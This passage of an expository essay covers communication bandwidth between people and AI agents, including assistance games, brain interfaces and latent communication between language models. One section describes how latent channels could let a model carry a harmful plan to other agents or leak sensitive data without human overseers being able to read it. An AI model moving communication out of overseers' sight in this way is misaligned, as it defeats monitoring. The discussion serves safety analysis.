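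In a second experiment, when the pictures showed things such as boots and mittens, 64% of listeners who heard a color word chose the object that the reasoning favored. Listeners who heard a shape word were still close to chance. Each person saw a single trial, spent about 16 seconds on it and had no real partner, so the results may understate what people do in conversation. Still, most listeners missed information that the speakers had put into their choice of words. This is a point in favor of more bandwidth, because a second word would have identified the object without that reasoning.

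The model is also simpler than conversation. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a review of the field, notes that applications had covered only single turns and that the model assumes the speaker chooses from a known, fixed set of utterances. Ruth can list the four words Dan might have used for an icon, but not all the emails he might have written.

### Intent in movement

An agent can also choose its actions partly to show its partner what it intends. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates this with two agents in a small maze. The agents start at opposite ends and succeed if both finish at the same button, red or blue. They cannot talk, but each can observe the other's movements.

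In one version, a leader knows that the right button is red and a follower doesn't. The leader's shortest route takes three moves, but the first two follow a central corridor that leads equally to both buttons, so the follower can't tell which button is right until the last move. A detour around the edge takes five moves but heads toward the red side from the start.

The leader scores each route on how well it reaches the goal and on how much uncertainty it removes about what the pair are doing. Across 100 runs, leaders strongly favored the detour in the first five rounds. From about the tenth round, when the follower had become fairly sure of the goal, leaders were more likely to take the short route. Maisto and colleagues note that people in the same kind of maze also take the short route only when they think their partner is nearly certain.

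The researchers then removed the part of the score that rewards reducing uncertainty. Leaders took the detour much less often, and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly. In another version, where neither agent knew the goal, the researchers stopped the agents from inferring anything from each other's movements. The agents still found out after each round whether they had succeeded, but they performed drastically worse and kept switching between the buttons.

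The leader takes two extra moves to make its positions more informative. The follower sees one position per move on either route, so the channel's bandwidth is the same. Dan could do something similar by first writing the part of his code that interacts with Ruth's, even if another order would be quicker for him.

### What a question is worth

With a two-way channel, Ruth can ask Dan instead of waiting for him to choose an informative word or action. Asking also gives her a way to catch a misunderstanding. Huang and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks a colleague to bring "the blue component on the shelf". The colleague can bring it if there is only one, but needs to ask for the model number if there are several.

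Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the listener would do with the answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a prior over what the person might want and updates it by observing what the person does. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn.

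In their example, a robot makes office supplies for someone whose preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At first, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

If the listener learns nothing before acting, its average estimate of θ is 0.5. Ninety of either item would be worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is always worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

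The robot can now ask, "Do you prefer paperclips to staples?" If the answer is yes, θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average. If the answer is no, 90 staples are worth the same. The value of a question is the average result with the answer minus the average result without it, here 67.5 − 50 = 17.5. The robot should ask as long as asking lowers the result by less than that.

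If the robot knew θ exactly, it would do only slightly better. It would make 50 of each item when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 and 90 of the preferred item otherwise, for an average of about 67.8. One bit therefore provides 98% of the gain from knowing the person's taste perfectly.

A different one-bit question would not improve the robot's decision. Suppose the robot asks, "Do you feel strongly about it?", and the person says yes if θ is below 0.25 or above 0.75. The person would say yes half the time, so the answer again reduces the robot's uncertainty about θ by exactly one bit. But the average of θ is still 0.5 after either answer, so the robot still makes 50 of each.

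A person who can't answer questions can teach by example. In the same game, the person first makes two items while the robot watches. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would normally make two of them, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a general preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on the first two items, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best arrangement the person does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

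They also simulated a robot that learned where to go on a map by watching a person steer it. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from routes designed to teach than from routes that collected the most reward. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the second-best one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found the same kind of teaching in the solutions to larger games, and a robot achieved more for the person when it interpreted the behavior as teaching.

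These solutions assume that the pair can agree on a strategy in advance, much like the ideal teams in the previous section. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both a robot and its user to follow such an agreement.

### AI models that ask

Several recent systems have language models choose questions using a version of this calculation. In *CLAIM* (2026), researchers had models generate candidate questions and simulate a user's answer to each, then picked the question whose answer most reduced the entropy of the models' possible replies. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that works similarly, treating products as hypotheses about what the customer wants. The assistant asked more informative questions than the alternatives and was more likely to find the product the customer preferred.

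A rule of this kind rates the two questions about paperclips equally, since each removes one bit of uncertainty about θ. That matters little when the task is to find one particular product, because nearly anything that narrows the list helps. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant instead estimates how much better its action would be after each answer. It predicts the answers by role-playing users with different intents. This is closer to the calculation above, though the assistant looks only one question ahead.

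*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) shows how much a model can gain from asking questions. Researchers removed details from requests and trained models to recover them by questioning a simulated user, who could be patient or impatient. In tests with a patient user, where the number of questions matched the number of missing details, training with patient users raised the utility the model recovered by 50.6 points, and training with impatient users raised it by 48.7. These gains largely disappeared when the models couldn't ask anything, which suggests that they had mostly learned to get information from the user rather than to guess better what people want.

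The models were worse at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of missing details, the model trained with patient users got about 1.9 fewer answers on average than under the fixed rule, and the one trained with impatient users got about 4.8 fewer. Both left information unrecovered although they could have asked for it. A higher limit would not have helped a model that stopped before reaching it.

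### When behavior fits more than one goal

All of these methods depend on a model of how people with different goals would speak or act. If the model is wrong, more evidence can make the listener more confident in the wrong answer. The listener can't always tell from the evidence alone which model is right.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize the problem by dividing a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior π = p(R). Any behavior is compatible with any goal, because a planner could produce that behavior regardless of the goal.

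Suppose Dan always picks the slower of two compression formats, which makes smaller files. He may want small files and choose sensibly, want speed and get every such choice backwards, or not care and be following a habit. If each account predicts the same choice every time, watching him for another year won't show which is right. A long explanation from Dan won't help either if the same planning process produces what he writes, because someone who wants speed but gets everything backwards would also write that he wants small files.

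Ruth would normally dismiss this possibility as unlikely. Suppose she starts with no idea whether Dan wants small files or speed, but thinks that 95% of people choose sensibly and 5% consistently choose the opposite of what they want. After seeing him choose small files once, she is 95% sure that he wants them. After a thousand identical choices she is still 95% sure, because Dan would make the same choices if he wanted speed and chose backwards. About 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, and more bandwidth won't remove it unless Dan sends something that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

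Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from his behavior. An account in which he wants nothing and just acts as he does is about as short as any. An account in which he wants the opposite and plans backwards is only two minus signs longer than one in which he wants something and plans well. They also argue that the true account of a person's wants and biases is complicated, and conjecture that it is therefore unlikely to be the simplest one that fits. This conjecture is weaker, because a complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behavior. But the point about minus signs doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

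People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation alone.

An observer can infer a lot about what people believe by making ordinary assumptions about what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. By also restricting the form that beliefs could take, they could work out from the serves what the players believed about their chances. Ruth does the same when she assumes that Dan wants a working program and uses his edits to work out what he thinks her code does.

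How much an observer can infer about a person's goals from their behavior depends on what the observer assumes about how the person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero, the observer can in general infer only the preferred action in each situation. If the person also chooses options less often the worse they are, the observer can estimate how much better one option is than another, with bounded error. The rational speech act model makes this second kind of assumption about a speaker's choice of words. Real people's mistakes are less regular, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from the standard rules before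 the inferred goal is wrong. It also shows that several goals usually remain possible even under the correct rule.

That often does no harm. If all the remaining goals would lead to the same edit, Ruth doesn't need to know which one is Dan's. It becomes a problem when she has to predict what he would want in a new situation, or when her assumptions don't fit him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Assumptions that work between two human programmers may also fail if Dan is an AI model with habits no person has.

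### When there is no settled intent to find

Dan may not know what he wants, or may not have decided yet. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. They also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. They use these findings to show how complicated human bias is, but the findings could also mean that some people had no fixed preference until somebody asked. The assistance game excludes this possibility because the person in it knows θ from the start.

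This can make a question harmful. Suppose the person in the office supplies game agrees with whatever the robot mentions first. The answer then carries no information about θ, but a robot that trusts it will make 90 of one item, worth 45 on average, when it could have got 50 without asking. If the answer is right with probability q, acting on it is worth 22.5 + 45q on average, which is better than not asking only if q is above about 61%.

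If Dan hasn't chosen between two formats, even a brain interface that showed Ruth everything in his mind wouldn't reveal a choice. She would do better to propose one of the formats and ask him to commit to it.

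## Channels wider than language: brain interfaces and direct exchange between AI models

So far, Ruth and Dan have had to put what they want to tell each other into words. Engineers are developing two kinds of channel that could avoid this. Companies such as Neuralink implant electrodes in people's brains to let them control computers without moving. Other researchers connect language models so that one model passes its internal numbers to another without writing anything. Both could in principle carry thousands of times as much information as speech or text.

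### Musk's case for faster human output

In *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk argues that people send information to computers so slowly that it weakens the link between the two. He compares a person to a plant that someone would like to make happy but that doesn't say much. He thinks AI would be easier to align with what people collectively want if they could send information a thousand to a million times faster. He says this may help with AI safety, but that he wouldn't call it a sure thing.

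*Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a forum post, quotes a 2016 interview in which Musk said that the link between the brain and its digital extension "just has a bandwidth issue". He said that people who merged with AI through a better link would solve the problem of controlling it. The post adds that it isn't clear what merging would mean and that the strategy seems unpopular among AI safety researchers.

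The 2024 argument depends on all three steps of the claim about bandwidth. People have to send more information relevant to what they want, the AI has to interpret it correctly, and the AI has to act on it. The comparison with the plant assumes the last step, because the person looking at the plant already wants to make it happy.

Earlier in the same interview, Musk gives a reason to doubt the first step. He describes speech as compression, in which a speaker reduces an idea to a few syllables and hopes the listener will unpack them into something similar. He says this loses a lot but may also be useful, because people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most. With a higher data rate, he expects them to become far more verbose. Although he would rather have a computer with more memory, he says he thought about every byte on his first one, which had 8 kilobytes, whereas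 a phone app that only displays a greeting now takes up several megabytes.

If a link sent Ruth everything in Dan's head, he wouldn't have to choose what she needs to know. She would have to pick it out herself, and she knows less about his plan than he does.

Musk also points out that a speaker can convey more without a faster channel. One precise word may replace ten simple ones, and mentioning an idea the listener already knows brings to mind everything they associate with it.

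### How fast people form intentions

Musk estimates that a person communicates at less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens in a day. His estimate counts each token as one bit and includes time spent asleep. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average. At that rate, a person sends 86,400 bits in about 37 minutes of talking.

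Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that deliberate human behavior runs at only about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is a typist who writes 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

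The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Coupé's team estimated how predictable each syllable was from the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole sentence can predict the next syllable better, so less of what they hear is new.

Brain implants are already close to the lower figure. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at about eight bits per second. Musk said this was twice the previous record, although only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. He hoped for 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

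Whether that would help depends on how fast people decide what to send. If a person forms deliberate choices at F bits per second and the channel can carry C, the rate at which choices get through is at most

R = min(C, F).

For someone who can hardly move or speak, the capacity of their communication channel (C) is far below the rate at which they can make deliberate choices (F), and a better implant could change their life. Musk's example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated very slowly through a computer. But if F is about 10 bits per second, raising C from 8 to 10 increases communication by a quarter, and raising it from 10 to a million adds nothing, because deliberate choices would fill only 0.001% of the channel. Zheng and Meister reach the same conclusion about Neuralink and suggest that a telephone would serve as well.

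Zheng and Meister mostly measured people doing things with their bodies, but they found similar information rates for tasks that need little movement, such as memorizing a shuffled pack of cards. Slow fingers and mouths are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. They may still be part of it, since a person may be able to picture a scene in a moment and need ten minutes to describe it. Nobody has yet tested this with a fast link from one healthy brain to another.

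The limit also applies only to what people choose to send. The forum post suggests using brain recordings differently, as extra data about how someone reacts. A person who judges an AI's answer normally gives a yes or no, which carries at most one bit, or a score out of ten, which carries at most 3.3 bits. A commenter on the post suggests that a brain interface could read many reactions at once, such as how funny, exciting or disgusting the person finds an answer. Fifteen scores out of ten could carry up to 50 bits, though less in practice because the reactions would be correlated.

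Engineers would still have to train a system to infer feelings from those recordings, probably by showing people things and asking how they felt. The post leaves open whether this would work better than a finer rating scale. It also notes that AI safety researchers weren't using cheaper signals such as facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate, partly because they thought language was more promising.

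A reaction is also different from an intent. If Ruth's message briefly annoys Dan, a recording might show his annoyance, but she couldn't learn from it where he is going to put his code. If he hasn't decided yet, there is no plan to record. In the earlier example of the robot making office supplies, one well-chosen yes-or-no question provided 98% of the gain from knowing the person's taste perfectly. An AI that asked good questions could learn a lot from a person at 10 bits per second.

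### Helping without a wider link

In 2025, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) improved a brain interface by adding an AI copilot, a program that infers what the user wants to do and helps them do it. Four people, one of them paralyzed, wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp. They moved a cursor to targets on a screen and used a robotic arm to move blocks around a table. With the copilot, the paralyzed participant's rate of hitting targets was 3.9 times as high. That participant also moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but couldn't complete the task without it.

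Joint action improved because the AI copilot made better use of a few noisy bits from the cap, with extra information from the situation, such as where the blocks were. The cap's connection to the brain had no more bandwidth with the copilot than without it.

But a copilot that relies on context can also override the user. Suppose the robotic arm is near a red block, and from experience the copilot gives a 90% chance that the user wants the red one and 10% that they want the blue one. The user wants the blue one. The brain signal is noisy, but three times as likely if the user wants blue as if they want red. By Bayes' rule, the copilot's belief in red becomes

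0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 75%,

so it helps the user pick up the wrong block.

The UCLA tasks don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the experimenters assigned the goals and the copilots were built for a small set of them. In daily life, a user may have a goal that is rare in the copilot's data, and the more strongly the copilot favors other goals, the more evidence the user must provide to override it.

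This is a good reason to want more bandwidth from the brain. If the user can send three independent signals of the same strength instead of one, the evidence for blue is 27 to 1, and the copilot's belief in blue rises to 75%. But a reliable "stop" signal would need only one bit, and might protect the user's control better than a large increase in speed.

### How language models exchange internal states

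Language models can share information without first putting it into words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of latent communication, in which models exchange internal numerical states instead of text.

1. The sending model turns each token it has read into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token.
2. It passes the embeddings through a series of layers. Each layer revises them in the light of the earlier tokens, and its output for a token is called a hidden state.
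3. From the last hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one.
4. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next.
5. The recipient turns the finished text back into embeddings and runs them through its own layers.

When a language model picks a token, it discards most of the calculation behind it. Suppose Dan is a language model writing where the compression code will go, and it gives "after" a 55% chance and "before" 45%. Ruth reads only "after". From Dan's hidden state, she could also learn that "before" was almost as likely.

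Researchers have tried several ways to pass more information between models. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025), one model sends another a single hidden state. Each model processes its own prompt and stops partway through its layers. The researchers then replace the recipient's hidden state for its last token with the sender's, and the recipient continues from there. They also tried adding or averaging the two states.

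*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system in which the sender transmits the last-layer hidden state behind every token of its plan. A small trained network called an adapter adjusts these states, and the recipient receives them in place of ordinary embeddings. The researchers also train the sender to produce shorter sequences of states without writing any text.

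*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which each model passes its cache to the next. The cache holds keys and values, two sets of numbers that each layer stores for every token so that the model can look back at earlier tokens without recalculating them. A model uses a simple calculation to make its last hidden state resemble an embedding, then feeds it back in as its next input, usually repeating this a few dozen times. Afterwards, the system copies the cache from all the layers and places it in front of the next model's own, so the next model can look back at the earlier work as if it had done it itself. Only the last model writes its answer in words.

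### What the extra capacity is worth

Liu compares the capacity of the two channels. A token chosen from a typical vocabulary conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can store more than 40,000. For instance, a list of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. *StateBridge* (2026) gives the limit for a whole text message. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, 64 tokens can carry at most

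64 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 1,101 bits,

whatever the hidden states behind them contained. Different hidden states can produce the same tokens, and the recipient can't tell which ones did.

The 40,000 bits measure storage capacity, which, like the capacity of Shannon's teletype, doesn't depend on the content of the message. If the recipient does the same thing after a small change in the numbers, the bits that record the change are of no use to it. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that the hidden states in a team of four agents left the vast majority of the available space effectively unused. The states revealed the type of task and each agent's role almost perfectly, but a partner in a team with fixed roles would usually know both already.

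Even 1,101 bits are far more than many decisions need. For example, three bits are enough to tell Dan's eight possible plans apart. A wider channel can still help if text leaves out something important, or if a model is bad at putting it into words.

### When one agent knows something the other doesn't

Ramesh and Li tested this with two games. In one, the sender's prompt described a person at a landmark, such as the Acropolis of Athens, and the recipient had to name the country. In the other, the sender had a tip sheet about three companies and the recipient had to choose one to invest in. Both agents ran on the same Llama model, with either 3 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

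| What the recipient gets | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip sheets, 3B | Tip sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the sender | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| A text message | 69 | 77 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| A hidden state | 78 | 83 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| The sender's whole prompt | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

These are the clearest gains for latent communication over text, because the recipient needed information that only the sender had. But the last row also used text, since Ramesh and Li gave one model both prompts. The sender could in principle have come close to that result by copying its prompt into the message. So the text channel had enough bandwidth, and sharing the hidden state made up for senders writing worse messages than they could have.

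The games also show that accuracy depends heavily on how the recipient takes in the message. With the smaller model in the countries game, adding the sender's hidden state to the recipient's gave 34% correct answers, averaging the two gave 36%, and replacing the recipient's state with the sender's gave 78%. The sender passed on the same numbers each time, so the difference came only from how the system combined them. Ramesh and Li suggest that adding or averaging produces a state unlike any the recipient normally works with.

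They also tested pairs of different models on questions that both could see, comparing passing a hidden state with a debate in which each model wrote an answer, read the other's and revised its own. Passing a hidden state did better than debate on five of the seven sets of questions and tied on one. It scored 47% against 37% in formal logic and 78% against 71% in college biology. But in school mathematics, debate scored 75% against 64%. Arithmetic may benefit from one model writing out the steps and another reading them, which a single hidden state doesn't allow.

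### Cutting the message to eight vectors

Du and colleagues tested longer latent messages on simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. One agent made a plan, and the other, the actor, had 20 moves to carry out the task. These are the success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks similar to those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

| Message to the actor | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
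|---|---|---|
| Full sequence of hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Eight vectors from a trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| Text plan | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Text plan, with a model trained to use one | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| No message, with a model trained to work alone | 65.7% | 62.7% |

The full latent message did best on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. When the same actor read both kinds of message, the latent message beat text by about six percentage points on familiar tasks, but that actor had learned mainly to read hidden states. Against a model trained to use text plans, the lead was 3.3 points on familiar tasks and half a point, or less than one task, on the 134 unfamiliar ones.

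Du and colleagues describe the results with eight vectors, about 1.8% of the usual message length, as competitive. On familiar tasks, cutting the message that far lowered the score by only four points, but that left it less than a point above the score of a model trained to work alone. On unfamiliar tasks, the actor did slightly worse with eight vectors than with no message at all, even though by the usual count the vectors could store around 320,000 bits, about 290 times as much as a 64-token text message.

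The actor did make some use of the content of the full messages. When the researchers swapped in a message from a different task, its success rate fell to about the level with no message. But when they replaced each message with random vectors that had the same average and pattern of variation, the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded on 64.9% of unfamiliar tasks, almost as many as with the real message. The average may have carried some information about the task, but the order and detail of the hidden states seem to have added little for this model. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, depended on them much more, and its success rate on unfamiliar tasks fell from 57.5% to 34.3%.

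The actor also had to learn to use the messages, and until it did, more information per message made it perform worse. Without the adapter, it wrote fluent responses but succeeded in only about 4% of tasks, far fewer than with no message. Du and colleagues introduced the hidden states gradually during training by mixing them with the embeddings of ordinary text. When they left out this step, the actor succeeded in 33% of familiar tasks and 21% of unfamiliar ones.

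That learning may not carry over to other tasks, whereas Ruth and Dan can use the same English to discuss backups, compression and lunch. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) used adapters trained for particular tasks, and early attempts to reuse them on different tasks brought no detectable benefit.

### When every agent sees the same question

Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how models represent ideas, one internal step of a 14-billion-parameter model using LatentMAS can in theory express about as much as 471 tokens of text. At that rate, 40 steps would match almost 19,000 tokens.

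Tests on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and programming compared LatentMAS with teams that did the same jobs in text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in turn. In another, specialists passed their work to a summarizer. LatentMAS was more accurate than text by an average of 2.8% in the first arrangement and 4.6% in the second, but the difference varied between tasks. With the largest model, LatentMAS solved 86.5% of one set of programming problems, while the text teams solved 81.1%. With the smallest, it solved 88.2% of school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than the text teams' 89.8%.

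Accuracy generally rose with more internal steps up to around 40 to 80, then leveled off or fell. Zou and colleagues attributed this to redundant or less useful information.

In both arrangements, every agent could see the question, so none had private information about the task to share. An improvement could therefore come from extra computation, even if the agents learned nothing from each other. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by swapping messages in LatentMAS. The study compared the recipient's scores when it received the real message, no message, or a message the sender had produced for a different problem. The last of these has the form of a real message but the wrong content.

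On competition mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters gained 15 percentage points from the real message and 8.3 from a message about another problem, so only 6.7 points depended on the content. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 points from the real message and 8.1 from the wrong one. The 1.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, since this test used only 40 problems.

On school mathematics, the smaller model's score fell by only one point. But a message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so the right content made a difference of 5.2 points. Someone who looked only at the final score might have concluded that the message had no effect.

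Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the recipient had produced itself using the same amount of computation. The smaller model did about as well on school mathematics with its own message as with its partner's. On competition mathematics, the larger model scored 10 points higher with its partner's message than with its own. So a second agent sometimes contributes something, but a higher team score isn't enough to show it.

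In another test of LatentMAS, *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* removed the transfer between agents altogether and found that the system did about as well as the full version, or better, on mathematics and science. In programming, latent collaboration beat a single agent. Agents that communicated in text did substantially better still, but took much longer.

The problem of shared questions affects other systems too. *Latent Cache Flow* points out that an earlier method of translating caches between different models works one token at a time and needs both models to have read the same text. That makes it unsuitable for agents with different information, which have the most to gain from communicating.

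### What text leaves out

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, set out to show that models understand things they can't fully express in text. Wenzel used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into separate features, each responding to some pattern in the text. Putting a hidden state into words and having a model read them replaced 88% of the original features with different ones. A simple classifier identified the concept involved 99.4% of the time from the features, even in a form 28 times smaller than the full hidden states, compared with 80.4% from text.

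The wider channel's advantage disappeared when the agents had to use the information. On tasks that required recognizing concepts across languages, the latent channel matched text but never beat it. Adding latent features to a text message didn't help either. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly or entirely described surface form, such as wording, and had little to do with the meaning that mattered for the task.

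If Dan writes "I'll compress the file after your backup runs", Ruth doesn't learn which other phrasings he considered. His hidden states might reveal them, and a classifier might use them to tell his messages apart. But Ruth would write the same code with or without that information. Wenzel's tasks were fairly simple, and he suggests that latent communication might have an advantage for more complex concepts.

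### Faster communication

The gains in speed are larger and more consistent than the gains in accuracy. Teams using LatentMAS were about four times as fast as the same teams using text, and their agents wrote 71 to 84% fewer tokens. Interlat took 9.2 seconds to produce a full message and 0.2 seconds to produce eight vectors. Ramesh and Li's method used less than a quarter of the computation of a text debate.

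This is because a model writes text one token at a time and has to run through its layers again for each token. The recipient then has to process the whole message. To send a hidden state, the sender runs only some of its layers, once.

The saving isn't guaranteed, especially if the agents run on different machines. Liu gives the condition for a transfer to pay off:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject.

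Here S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms are the time the agents save by not using text, and the time it takes to set up the transfer, adapt the message to the recipient and insert it. A 4-gigabyte cache takes four seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second. If skipping the text saves only two seconds, text would be faster.

Faster communication can improve joint action when a late message would be useless, and agents could use the time they save to check their work or consider more options. But these benefits come from lower latency and less computation, and they don't require agents to understand each other better than they would through text.

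### What people can no longer read

People can read the messages that AI agents send each other in text, but they may lose that ability when the agents switch to a wider channel. Suppose a manager named Mei oversees two AI models, Ruth and Dan. If Dan tells Ruth in text which of his eight plans he has chosen, Mei can also gain three bits of information about his plan. If he sends the same information as a list of numbers, Ruth may still gain three bits, but Mei gains none she can use.

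*Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post about LatentMAS, raises a safety problem with agents passing caches to each other instead of text. When agents must hand over their work as text, a model that has begun to plan something harmful can pass on the plan only by hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences. The post warns that a cache could carry even a partly formed plan to the next model without the first model having to disguise it.

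Latent messages can also leak information. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns that they may contain sensitive data even though people can't read them. Dan might send a customer's password along with his plan, and Mei would have no easy way to notice.

Researchers have some ways to recover what she loses. Zou and colleagues built a debugging mode that turns an agent's internal steps into text. Ramesh and Li suggest translating a hidden state by looking at what it leads the recipient to believe. They also argue that the trade-off is basic, because the extra numbers that let a message carry more also make it hard to read.

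Designers can also combine the two channels in a hybrid protocol such as *HyLaT* (2026), in which agents exchange both human-readable text and vectors that carry more detail. Liu recommends this where people need to audit the agents, but warns that the text and vectors have to match. He cites earlier research that found that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache.

The text and the vectors can conflict even without tampering. Dan could write that he will compress after the backup, while the attached vectors lead Ruth to write code for the opposite order. Mei could test for this by keeping the text and replacing the vectors, as Zhang and Emu did with latent messages. If Ruth then writes different code, she was getting information from the original vectors that Mei couldn't see in the text.

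## Shared meaning, turn-taking and common knowledge

Unlike an ideal team, people usually have to settle what their messages mean while they talk. Suppose Dan writes, "I'll put mine after the backup." He means that his code will run once the backup has finished, but Ruth thinks he means a place further down the file. More bandwidth would let him add a clarifying sentence, but he has no reason to do so unless he learns that she misread him.

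### Repairing a misunderstanding

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how two people build common ground, which is what they take each other to know and accept. What a speaker says becomes part of it only once both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for what they are doing. Clark and Brennan call the process of reaching that point grounding.

Clark and Brennan give an example from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara, with some stumbling, whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Barbara seems to have understood the start of the question and heard the end without being sure what he meant by it. By repeating only the end, she showed Alan which part to confirm, and he could do so in one word. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't really asked his question until he said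 "yeah", because Barbara didn't yet know what he was asking.

A listener can also miss a message, or notice it without hearing it properly. If Ruth never saw Dan's message, a longer explanation won't help her, and he should send it again. He needs to know what went wrong before he can make good use of extra bandwidth.

Dan can't learn much from silence, so people look for positive evidence that their partner has understood. A listener can say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or reply in a way that makes sense only if they understood. But "uh huh" is also a message, and the listener might want evidence that the speaker understood it. If every confirmation needed its own confirmation, nobody would finish a conversation. Clark and Brennan answer that some evidence doesn't need a separate message. When Barbara says "no", she answers the question and shows that she understood it. If Ruth replies,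 "Then I'll return the file path so you can use it," she also shows Dan that she understood him.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. In one study of British telephone directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, since one wrong digit would make it useless. Friends exchanging gossip can leave more of what they hear unchecked.

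Once a pair have built common ground, they can understand each other with much less communication. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes two people who had to identify the same figures repeatedly. They needed 54 words and six turns for one figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns on the third, and four words and two turns on the sixth. A stranger with ten times the bandwidth might not have done any better than this pair did on the sixth trial.

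Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect grounding, and the amount of information it can carry isn't one of them. Face-to-face conversation has six: people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as their partner produces them, can both send signals at once, and keep their turns in order. Email has only the other two, which let people reread messages and revise their own before sending them. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort in conversation, but typing it in a chat may interrupt the other person. When it is hard to change speakers, people try to do more in each turn, so they can go further wrong before anyone corrects them.

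### Seeing the work and being able to answer

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) measured what pairs lose without these ways of checking. Each pair built ten Lego models of six to eight blocks. For each one, a director told a builder how to copy a finished model that the builder couldn't see.

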